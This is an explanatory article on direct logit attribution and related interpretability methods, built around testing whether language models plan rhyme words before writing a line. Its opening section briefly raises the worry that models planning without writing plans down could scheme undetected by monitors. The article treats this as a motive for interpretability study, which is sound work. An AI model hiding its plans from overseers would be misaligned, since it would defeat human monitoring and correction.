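# Direct logit attribution and whether language models plan future words

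## Tokens, features and the question of planning ahead

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word rhymes well enough with "grab it" and fits the carrot and the hunger. A language model writes its text one small piece at a time, so it might have written a reasonable line about hunger and chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end. It might also have chosen the word before starting the line and built the rest to reach it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expected the model to choose the word at the end, but they found evidence that it did so before the line began.

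The couplet would read the same whether or not the model planned ahead, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out. They need to measure how much a given internal part raises or lowers the score of a given word, and the simplest such measure is direct logit attribution. They also need experiments to test whether parts that favour a later word cause the model to produce it and influence the words before it.

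Rhymes are a convenient test case for a broader worry about hidden planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model that can plan without writing its plan down might scheme without alerting its monitors. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, add that behavioural tests alone may underestimate how much of this happens.

### How a model scores the next word

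A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or other characters. A line break is usually a token too, and it is important here because it is the last token the model reads before the second line starts. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling rule picks one (in the carrot example, always the most likely), the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

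Nearly all current language models are transformers. The most useful way to picture one comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token at that position. Every layer then reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

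$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum (\text{attention outputs}) + \sum (\text{MLP outputs})$$

The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another, and in models of this type it can move information only from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers work within a single position. Each consists of many neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream.

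After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. If "rabbit" has a logit of 5 and "habit" a logit of 3, then "rabbit" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "habit", whatever the other logits are.

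Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can at most learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At "starving", this model would have no access to the carrot or the rhyme, so in a full transformer the information that makes "rabbit" a good ending has to come through attention.

### Why writing one token at a time does not settle it

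A model trained to predict the next token, and able to output only the next token, could still be preparing for tokens further ahead. At the line break, the model builds a vector that it uses to score candidates for the first token of the second line. Later positions can also read that vector through attention.

Suppose that by layer 20 the stream at the line break contains something that stands for "rabbit". When the model later processes "starving", the attention heads in layer 21 can read that information from the line break and copy it forward in time to affect the next word. Attention cannot read from later positions, so the vector at the line break cannot depend on the second line, and any information about "rabbit" there must have been computed from the first. Training can encourage the model to store such information early, because the error on a late word feeds back through attention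 to the earlier positions that the model drew on.

None of this shows that models plan. The same machinery also allows a model to work out the rhyme only when it needs it, with the heads at "starving" attending directly to "grab it". Any transformer with enough layers could use either method, and experiments are needed to find out which one a particular model uses. There is some precedent for planning ahead outside language. Ma and Rui cite work by Jenner and colleagues (2024) that found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. But chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, so it's a weak guide to how models write verse.

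### Features and how to find them

A residual vector with thousands of entries is hard to read directly, so researchers want to break it into parts that each mean something. The usual objection to using neurons, the obvious candidates, is that they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the standard explanation, called superposition, which is that a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once, because then they seldom interfere.

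If that is right, the meaningful units are directions in the vector space, and someone has to find them. These units go by the name of features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for them by training a small second network on a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a longer list of feature activations $c$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

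$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $f_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the vector that the feature contributes per unit of activation. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises large activations, which pushes most entries of $c$ to zero. Only a few features are therefore active for any given input, and ideally each corresponds to something a person would recognise.

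An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer by taking the layer's input and predicting its output, also using a sparse list of features. Researchers can then follow the computation from feature to feature instead of through the neurons, which are harder to follow.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. Each feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about a hundred active at any one token. The researchers substitute these features for the original MLP layers to get a "replacement model" that is easier to study.

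The replacement is far from exact. On a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement using the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a mechanism found in the replacement is a hypothesis that needs checking in the real model.

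Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose logits its decoder vector raises or lowers most. Some features are easier to understand from the tokens than from the passages. Ameisen and colleagues give these features labels of the form "say X", because they mainly promote one particular token.

### The dispute over neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers again argued for studying plain neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that start with one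 job and extend it to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" without the middle step. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and admits that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from work at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes when it fires, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases. Across the samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is a strong result, but it concerns single moments, and a neuron could still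 contribute different concepts in different contexts.

Even if individual neurons are legible, there may be too many of them to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers, which raised its loss (the error of its predictions) by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A hundred or so active features would be much more manageable, but the comparison is uneven because a replacement model that agrees with the original half the time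 has clearly lost something.

The choice between neurons and features matters less for the study of planning than it may seem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A feature does much the same with its decoder vector, so the arithmetic that shows which words a feature promotes also works for neurons. Some of the main experiments on rhyme use neither, because they operate on the whole residual vector.

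### Four kinds of experiment

Probing means training a small classifier to predict something, such as the coming rhyme word, from the activations at one position and layer. A high score shows that the activations contain this information, but Ma and Rui stress that it does not show that the model uses it.

Ablation means switching off a component, often by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what changes in the output. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, this mainly lowered the logit of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's".

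Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one, while it generates text. In one experiment, *What's the plan?* (2026) computed steering vectors from 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", then applied them at the line break of a new couplet to push its ending towards one word or the other.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt. Ma and Rui take the vector at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme, insert it, and count how often the second line switches to that rhyme.

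### Where measurement meets planning

Nobody can test millions of features one by one, so all the experiments on features must first narrow down the candidates. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes after it. To find features that might carry the plan, they took those active on the last word of the prompt and kept any that either raised the score of "accountant" (or of its opening letters) or had the word in at least five of their ten most activating texts. The first criterion measures a feature's direct effect on the logits.

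The carrot couplet calls for the same kind of search. At the line break, the next token is "His". A feature active there that raises the score of "rabbit" is a candidate plan, because "rabbit" would be wrong at that point but right six words later. The way to find such a feature is to measure which words' scores each feature raises.

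## How a feature's direct contribution to a word's logit is calculated

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each part of the model contributed to a word's score. This is possible because the last residual vector is a sum. The calculation takes little more than multiplication and addition, although the normalisation step just before the unembedding needs some care.

### Splitting one score into many

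Let $x$ be the last residual vector at the position where the model is about to write a token. The unembedding contains one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the logit of $t$ is the dot product $x \cdot w_t$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. If component $c$ added the vector $v_c$, then

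$$x \cdot w_t = \sum_c v_c \cdot w_t$$

where the embedding counts as one of the components. A component's term is positive when its vector points in broadly the same direction as the token's vector, and negative when it points the other way.

Models rescale $x$ before they apply the unembedding. Many, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square, $s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}$, and multiplies each entry by a gain learned in training. The gains are the same on every prompt, so researchers can multiply them into the unembedding vectors beforehand, which gives a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* explains that the same method works for the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, a linear step that can be included in $u_t$, and adds a bias, which adds the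 same amount to a token's logit on every prompt.

The scale $s$ is harder to handle because it depends on all the components at once and can't be divided exactly among them. The usual solution is to run the model on the prompt, record the value of $s$, and treat it as a constant. Each logit is then a sum again, with every term divided by the same number.

A feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$ adds $a\,d$ to the stream, so its direct contribution to token $t$ is

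$$\frac{a\,(d \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so researchers can also split its contribution by source token. In the carrot couplet, this could show how much of the score for "rabbit" came from "grab it" through a head at "starving".

The approach goes back to the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. They expanded the equations of small attention-only models to write the logits as a sum over paths, each leading from an input token to the output. One path runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding, and in a one-layer model each of the others passes through a single attention head. They left out normalisation, noting that it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", which is the $s$ above.

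Deeper models have later layers that read what a component wrote and respond to it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes this in one line for an attention head with output $h$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U h + W_U R(h)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(h)$ is the rest of the computation, including any changes $h$ causes in later layers. Direct logit attribution measures only the first term, so it leaves out any indirect effect, which is in the second.

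In practice, the contributions add up to nearly the right total. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3.5-2B a prompt about an unchecked source, ending "The appropriate next action is to". The logit for "verify" was 4.31 higher than the logit for "assume". With the scale held fixed, the contributions of the embedding and all the layers added up to 0.04 more than this difference.

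### A worked example

Here is an invented case with three dimensions instead of thousands. A feature has activation $a = 1.5$ and decoder vector $d = (2, 0, 1)$, and the scale is $s = 2$. The vector for "rabbit" is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the vector for "habit" is $(0.5, 1, 0)$. The feature's direct contributions are

$$\text{rabbit: } \frac{1.5 \times (2 + 0 + 1)}{2} = 2.25 \qquad \text{habit: } \frac{1.5 \times (1 + 0 + 0)}{2} = 0.75$$

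The feature gives "rabbit" 1.5 more than it gives "habit", which multiplies the odds of "rabbit" over "habit" by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

To see the rest of the score, we can suppose that the complete final vector is $(2, 2, 2)$, which has a root mean square of 2, and include a third token, "His", with the vector $(0, 3, 0)$.

| Token | From the feature | From everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
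| His | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| rabbit | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| habit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

"His" has the highest logit, but the feature contributes nothing to it. The feature's contribution to the logit of "rabbit" is larger than the logit itself, because the other contributions add up to a slightly negative number. The line break in the carrot couplet, where "His" comes next, is similar.

The table divides up the score the model produced, but it doesn't show what the model would do without the feature. Without the feature, the final vector would be $(-1, 2, 0.5)$, with a root mean square of about 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 2 would raise the logit of "His" from 3 to about 4.5, even though the feature contributed nothing to "His". The change is this large only because one feature makes up so much of a tiny vector. In a real model, many components add to the stream at each position, so losing one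 should usually change the scale far less.

### Features that write to several layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has several decoder vectors but only one activation. All these vectors enter the residual stream at the same position, so the direct contribution uses their sum:

$$\frac{a}{s}\Big(\sum_{\ell} d_\ell\Big) \cdot u_t$$

Suppose the feature in the example writes $(1, 0, 0)$ at layer 10, $(0.5, 0, 0)$ at layer 11 and $(0.5, 0, 1)$ at layer 12. The sum is $(2, 0, 1)$, as before, so the feature's direct contribution to the logit of "rabbit" is 2.25. Someone who looked only at layer 10 would calculate 0.75 and miss two thirds of the contribution.

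The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also link features directly to logits, but these links cover more than direct logit attribution does. The researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale, then count every route to the logit that avoids further MLP features, including routes on which attention heads carry a vector forward from an earlier token. In one of their examples, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features active on the word "Digital" link directly to the "DAG" logit, although "Digital" is several tokens back.

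In direct logit attribution as defined here, a feature contributes only to the logits at its own position. A "rabbit" feature at the line break can contribute directly to the logits for the first word of the second line, but not to those six words later, when the model writes "rabbit", because attention has to carry the information there. An attribution graph can include a link for that later effect, so "direct effect" may not refer to the same quantity in different studies.

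### Why only differences count

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, so a feature's contribution of 2.25 to the "rabbit" logit means little unless we know how much the feature contributes to the other tokens' logits.

Comparing two tokens cancels any amount that the feature adds to both logits. The feature's direct contribution to the difference between the logits of "rabbit" and "habit" is $a\,d \cdot (u_{\text{rabbit}} - u_{\text{habit}})/s$. This works well when there is an obvious word to compare against, such as "an" for "a", or another rhyme word. But the result depends on the word chosen, and it can be positive even when the feature lowers both logits.

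When there is no obvious word to compare against, researchers can subtract the average contribution over the whole vocabulary from each word's contribution. In the three-token example, the contributions are 2.25, 0.75 and 0. Their average is 1, so the centred values are 1.25 for "rabbit", −0.25 for "habit" and −1 for "His". The gap between "rabbit" and "habit" is still 1.5, but the value for "habit" is now negative.

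With the scale held fixed, the feature raises the probability of "habit" from about 9% to 14%, even though its centred contribution to that word is negative. Centring subtracts a plain average that counts all tokens equally, whereas softmax gives most weight to the likely ones, and here the most likely token, "His", gains nothing. Centred contributions are good for ranking the tokens that a feature favours, but they are less reliable for judging whether one word's probability goes up or down.

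Some models have another nonlinear step after the unembedding. Google's Gemma 2 models apply a softcap, a curve that squeezes large logits into a limited range. Contributions add up only before the cap. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a feature's direct effects on the vocabulary to help predict the side effects of steering with it. For Gemma-2-2B, it describes the shape of these effects, such as how concentrated they are on a few tokens, but does not compare their absolute size with that in other model families. He et al. likewise left two Gemma 4 models out of their main comparison because of the softcap.

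### Three readings that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the unembedding to produce lists of words in several ways, and their papers do not always make clear which one.

The logit lens applies this calculation to a whole residual vector. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist took vectors from the middle layers of GPT-2 and passed them through the model's final steps, skipping the later layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones, often well before the end, gave something close to the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", however, the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

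This might not have worked, because each layer could have used its own coordinates. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2's layers share coordinates because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations.

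The logit lens works much worse on some other models. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The paper's tuned lens, which adds a learned translation for each layer, gave interpretable predictions in those earlier layers.

A word's logit-lens score at a given layer is the total of everything that components have added up to that layer. In the worked example, "His" would have the highest score. A feature that favours "rabbit" can be present in the vector even if "rabbit" never ranks near the top.

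An active feature's direct contribution is one part of that total on one prompt. Calculating it requires running the model on that prompt, because $a$ and $s$ come from that run. In the example, the contribution is largest for "rabbit", at 2.25.

The third reading uses only the weights, not a prompt. Researchers calculate $d \cdot u_t$ for every token in the vocabulary and list the highest scores, sometimes called "top unembeds". For the example feature, the scores are 3 for "rabbit", 1 for "habit" and 0 for "His". The feature's contributions on a particular prompt are these scores multiplied by $a/s$, so their size changes between prompts but the order of the words doesn't. If the feature is inactive, "rabbit" is still at the top of the list, but the contribution is zero. The list therefore shows which words' logits the feature would raise most if it were active, but it can't show that the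 feature did anything in a given couplet.

### How many features have a clear list of words

Computing top unembeds for millions of features takes little compute, so it would be convenient if they were enough to label every feature. Liu and Deng (2026) tested how often the lists make sense in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, using autoencoder features from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One feature in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top words, and another has "your" in several spellings and languages.

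Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features met all three criteria in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over layers. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers is more informative, because it stayed much the same when they changed the thresholds.

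In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the first layers and more than half passed in the last. In the Gemma models, the share that passed was high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, while this Llama model uses separate ones. A Gemma feature that represents the current input word can therefore look like a feature for predicting that word. In an early layer of such a model, a feature with "rabbit" at the top of its list may show only that "rabbit" was in the text, not that the model plans to write it.

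Liu and Deng also tested whether the lists match what features do when a model runs. They took up to 100 coherent features per layer, removed each one on the prompt where it was most active, and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed an incoherent feature of the same strength at the same position. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for coherent features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the incoherent ones.

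A coherent list usually indicates a real effect on the output, though the effects were measured on the prompts where each feature was strongest and are presumably smaller on typical prompts. Roughly three quarters of the Gemma features had no coherent list by this standard, so the method gives little idea of what most features do. Some of them mainly influence which positions later attention heads attend to.

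Liu and Deng applied the final normalisation to each decoder vector by itself, since they had no full residual vector to normalise. This shortcut is fairly harmless because, with RMSNorm, it changes all of a feature's scores by the same factor and so keeps the list in the same order. However, the scores no longer measure the feature's direct contributions to the logits on any actual prompt.

### Breaking words into smaller parts

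Even a correct list of tokens can be a poor explanation. The word "bug" has a single unembedding vector, which has to serve for insects and for software faults. "Bug" and "insect" have two separate vectors despite their overlap in meaning. He and colleagues deal with this by training a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors themselves. Each token's vector becomes the average vector $\mu$, plus a weighted sum of shared directions $g_i$, plus a remainder:

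$$w_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, g_i + r_t$$

They call these directions readout features. Unlike the other features in this account, readout features are parts of the output vocabulary, and a model does not switch them on or off as it reads. Readout feature $i$ contributes $z_{t,i}(h \cdot g_i)$ to the score of token $t$, where $h$ is the vector the unembedding receives. Comparing two tokens cancels the average vector, as in the centring above.

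After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The readout features' contributions to this difference sum to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06, and the features that contribute most concern software defects. The error in this example is unusually small. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the median error was about 10%, and the reconstruction favoured the correct token of the pair 93% of the time.

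Combining the method with direct logit attribution can reveal large opposing effects behind a small total. In the "verify" example, the model's last layer contributed only 0.7 logits in favour of "verify" over "assume". Within that layer, readout features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits, but other features cancelled most of this.

Splitting a word's logit by feature could help in studying rhymes because it might separate the contribution of the word's sound or spelling from that of its meaning. In the open model Ministral-3-8B, separate groups of readout features for France, major cities and the spelling "par" support "Paris" after a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. A similar analysis of "rabbit" might show whether its score came from features for the animal, the spelling or both. The exact split would need to be interpreted with some caution, because two autoencoders trained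 on the same unembedding can reconstruct the same score but divide it differently.

He and colleagues also found a problem with lenses that have to be trained, such as the tuned lens: their top token depends partly on the training text. They trained one type of lens for Ministral twice, on English text and on Chinese text, and applied both to the same residual vectors. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens on all 80 test prompts, whereas two lenses trained on different samples of the same language differed on at most 10%. In a similar test on Qwen3.5-9B, with a question about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. The same readout feature contributed most to both.

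### A feature that predicts "board"

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared one feature's direct contribution to a word's logit with the effect of ablating the feature. They used GELU-2L, a small two-layer research transformer. The feature takes part in induction, the continuation of a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, if "blackboard" has appeared and the model then reads "black" again, the feature becomes active at the second "black".

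Passing the feature's decoder vector through the remaining weights to the vocabulary gives "board" the highest score. The researchers also switched the feature off wherever it was active in 10 million tokens of text. Predictions got worse, and 82% of the total increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token, so the weights and the ablation both indicate that the feature mainly promotes "board".

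The token a feature promotes most is still an incomplete description of the feature. Kissane and colleagues wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down "a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" even though the word hasn't appeared earlier in the text. The feature that promotes "board" stayed off, but it came on when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. The feature's direct effect on the logits showed which word it promotes, but finding out when it does so required examples of the feature in use.

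Other features in the same layer behave similarly. The researchers selected 586 that came mostly from the attention head behind the "board" feature. For each, they took the top token from the direct reading and tested whether the feature became active just before repeated uses of that token. By their criterion, 450 of the 586 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features to which that head contributed little.

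These conditions favour direct logit attribution. The "board" feature is in the model's last attention layer, so at most one MLP layer can act on its output before the unembedding, and the word it promotes is the next token. By contrast, a feature at the line break of a couplet in a large model may have dozens of layers after it, and the word it promotes may be a whole line away.

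## What the direct contribution leaves out

Later layers can strengthen or cancel what a feature writes, so its direct contribution may differ widely from its effect on the finished text. The direct contribution also includes only the feature's effect at its own token position, which is a more serious problem for detecting plans.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three kinds of effect by treating each component as a variable that a researcher can set by hand. Let $Y$ be a logit or a difference between two logits, $Z$ the component under study, and $M$ all the other components. On some prompt their values are $z$ and $m$. The researcher changes $Z$ to $z'$, and if the rest of the model then runs normally, the other components change to $m'$. The effects are

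$$\text{direct} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m)$$
$$\text{total} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$

To measure a component's direct effect on a logit, the researcher changes the component and holds everything else at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the component at its original value and sets everything else to the values it would have had in response to the change. For the total effect, the researcher changes the component and lets everything else respond. If the normalisation scale is fixed, a logit is a plain sum, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Otherwise, they may not add up exactly.

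Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of a component's being there instead of absent. Ablation measures the total effect of taking it away.

The two can differ a great deal, as the invented example from the previous section shows. The feature contributed 1.5 more to "rabbit" than to "habit", everything else contributed 1.0 less, and "rabbit" finished 0.5 ahead. Suppose one later component wrote all of that −1.0, with the scale held fixed. The component may have written it in response to the feature, or it may have written the same amount without the feature.

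| | Later component responds to the feature | Later component ignores the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "rabbit" with the feature on | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Lead of "rabbit" with the feature off | 0 | −1.0 |
| Direct effect of the feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Indirect effect | −1.0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Direct logit attribution gives the same two numbers, 1.5 and −1.0, in both columns, and only an intervention can distinguish them. Direct attribution can also understate a feature's effect. A feature that adds nothing directly to the "rabbit" logit may activate a later feature that adds a lot, so the first feature's direct effect is zero but its total effect is large.

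### A feature's direct reach ends at its own position

A feature can contribute directly only to the logits at its own position, as McGrath and colleagues also point out. A "rabbit" feature at the line break can therefore influence the last word of the second line only through attention. The feature can also act indirectly by changing the first word of that line, and so the text the model processes afterwards, but that text affects later positions through attention too.

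A direct contribution to "rabbit" at the line break is therefore not enough to show that the model has planned the word. The feature might be active only because the first line mentions a carrot, and it might not affect the computation at any later position.

The reverse mistake is also possible. A search that keeps only features with a high direct contribution could miss a feature that carries the plan but contributes nothing directly to "rabbit". Attention heads at later positions can pick up the feature's vector even if it lies in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Training might favour such a direction, because it penalises wrong predictions, and a strong push towards "rabbit" at the line break would make the model more likely to get the next line's first word wrong.

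Applying the method at the end of the line helps only a little. Splitting an attention head's contribution by source token can show that some of it came from the line break. But if an MLP layer then processes that information, the method attributes the resulting contribution to the MLP layer and doesn't show that the information came from the line break.

### Following a path through the model

An attribution graph can follow influence from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues build each graph for a single prompt, with nodes for the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the possible output tokens and the errors of the transcoder. The link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

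$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the source's decoder vectors, after travelling along the residual stream and through attention heads, match the direction that the target responds to.

Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, the computation between two features is linear. Each link is then the exact direct effect of one feature on another, and the links into a feature add up to its input, which determines how active it is. For a rhyme, a graph might link a "rabbit" feature at the line break to a "say rabbit" feature at the end of the line, and link that feature to the "rabbit" logit. If the "rabbit" feature has an activation of 2 and the weight between the two features is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the input of the "say rabbit" feature.

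A feature's total influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all the paths from it to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on 20 prompts, this sum predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's direct link to the logits did.

The links are exact only for the replacement model on that one prompt. The transcoder's features do not fully reproduce the MLP outputs, so the researchers add the missing part back as error nodes. These make the replacement model's outputs match the original's, but they have no incoming links and no interpretation. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers gave the model a request, written in jumbled letters, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

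Attention is the larger gap, because a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to those tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the tokens around option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

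An attribution graph of a couplet could show that information about "rabbit" came from the line break, but not why a head at "starving" attended to the line break. If a feature helped only by making a later head attend to the right position, the graph would have no link for that effect.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a "rabbit" feature kept a competing "habit" feature from becoming active, the graph would not show the "habit" feature, even though suppressing it might have been important in choosing the word.

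### What interventions can confirm

A graph describes a replacement model, so researchers have to test its paths in the original model. Changing a cross-layer feature by adding its decoder vector at every layer it writes to risks counting the same effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 produces before the researcher adds the layer 3 vector.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute the MLP outputs in that range once with the feature changed, and hold them at those values. Later layers then run as usual, except that the attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.

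The method provides only limited confirmation of a graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of some word. When researchers inhibit A, B will almost certainly drop, because freezing the attention patterns fixes the arithmetic linking A to B. Whether C and the word's logit also drop is more informative. The test can't measure effects that work through changes in attention patterns, because it keeps those patterns frozen.

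The results were good over short distances. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers.

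The researchers usually changed several features at once, chose the layer range that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed. These tests can support a rough account of which groups of features lead to which others. For a claim about the last word of a line, the more convincing experiment is to change something at the line break in the original model and let the model write the line without freezing its attention.

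### Later components can erase earlier ones

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear space in the residual stream by removing what earlier components had written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer research transformer. They measured how much of the output of one first-layer attention head remained in the stream at each later point. Nearly all of it remained until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of it across their samples.

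The researchers tested whether these six heads were reacting to the first one by removing the first head's output from what the later heads copied. This eliminated about 85% of the erasure in that layer.

The erasure distorts direct attribution for both the first head, which seems to make certain words more likely, and the later heads, which seem to make them less likely. On ordinary text, the first head's contributions to the gap between the model's top two tokens had a correlation of −0.702 with those of the later heads, and the later heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average.

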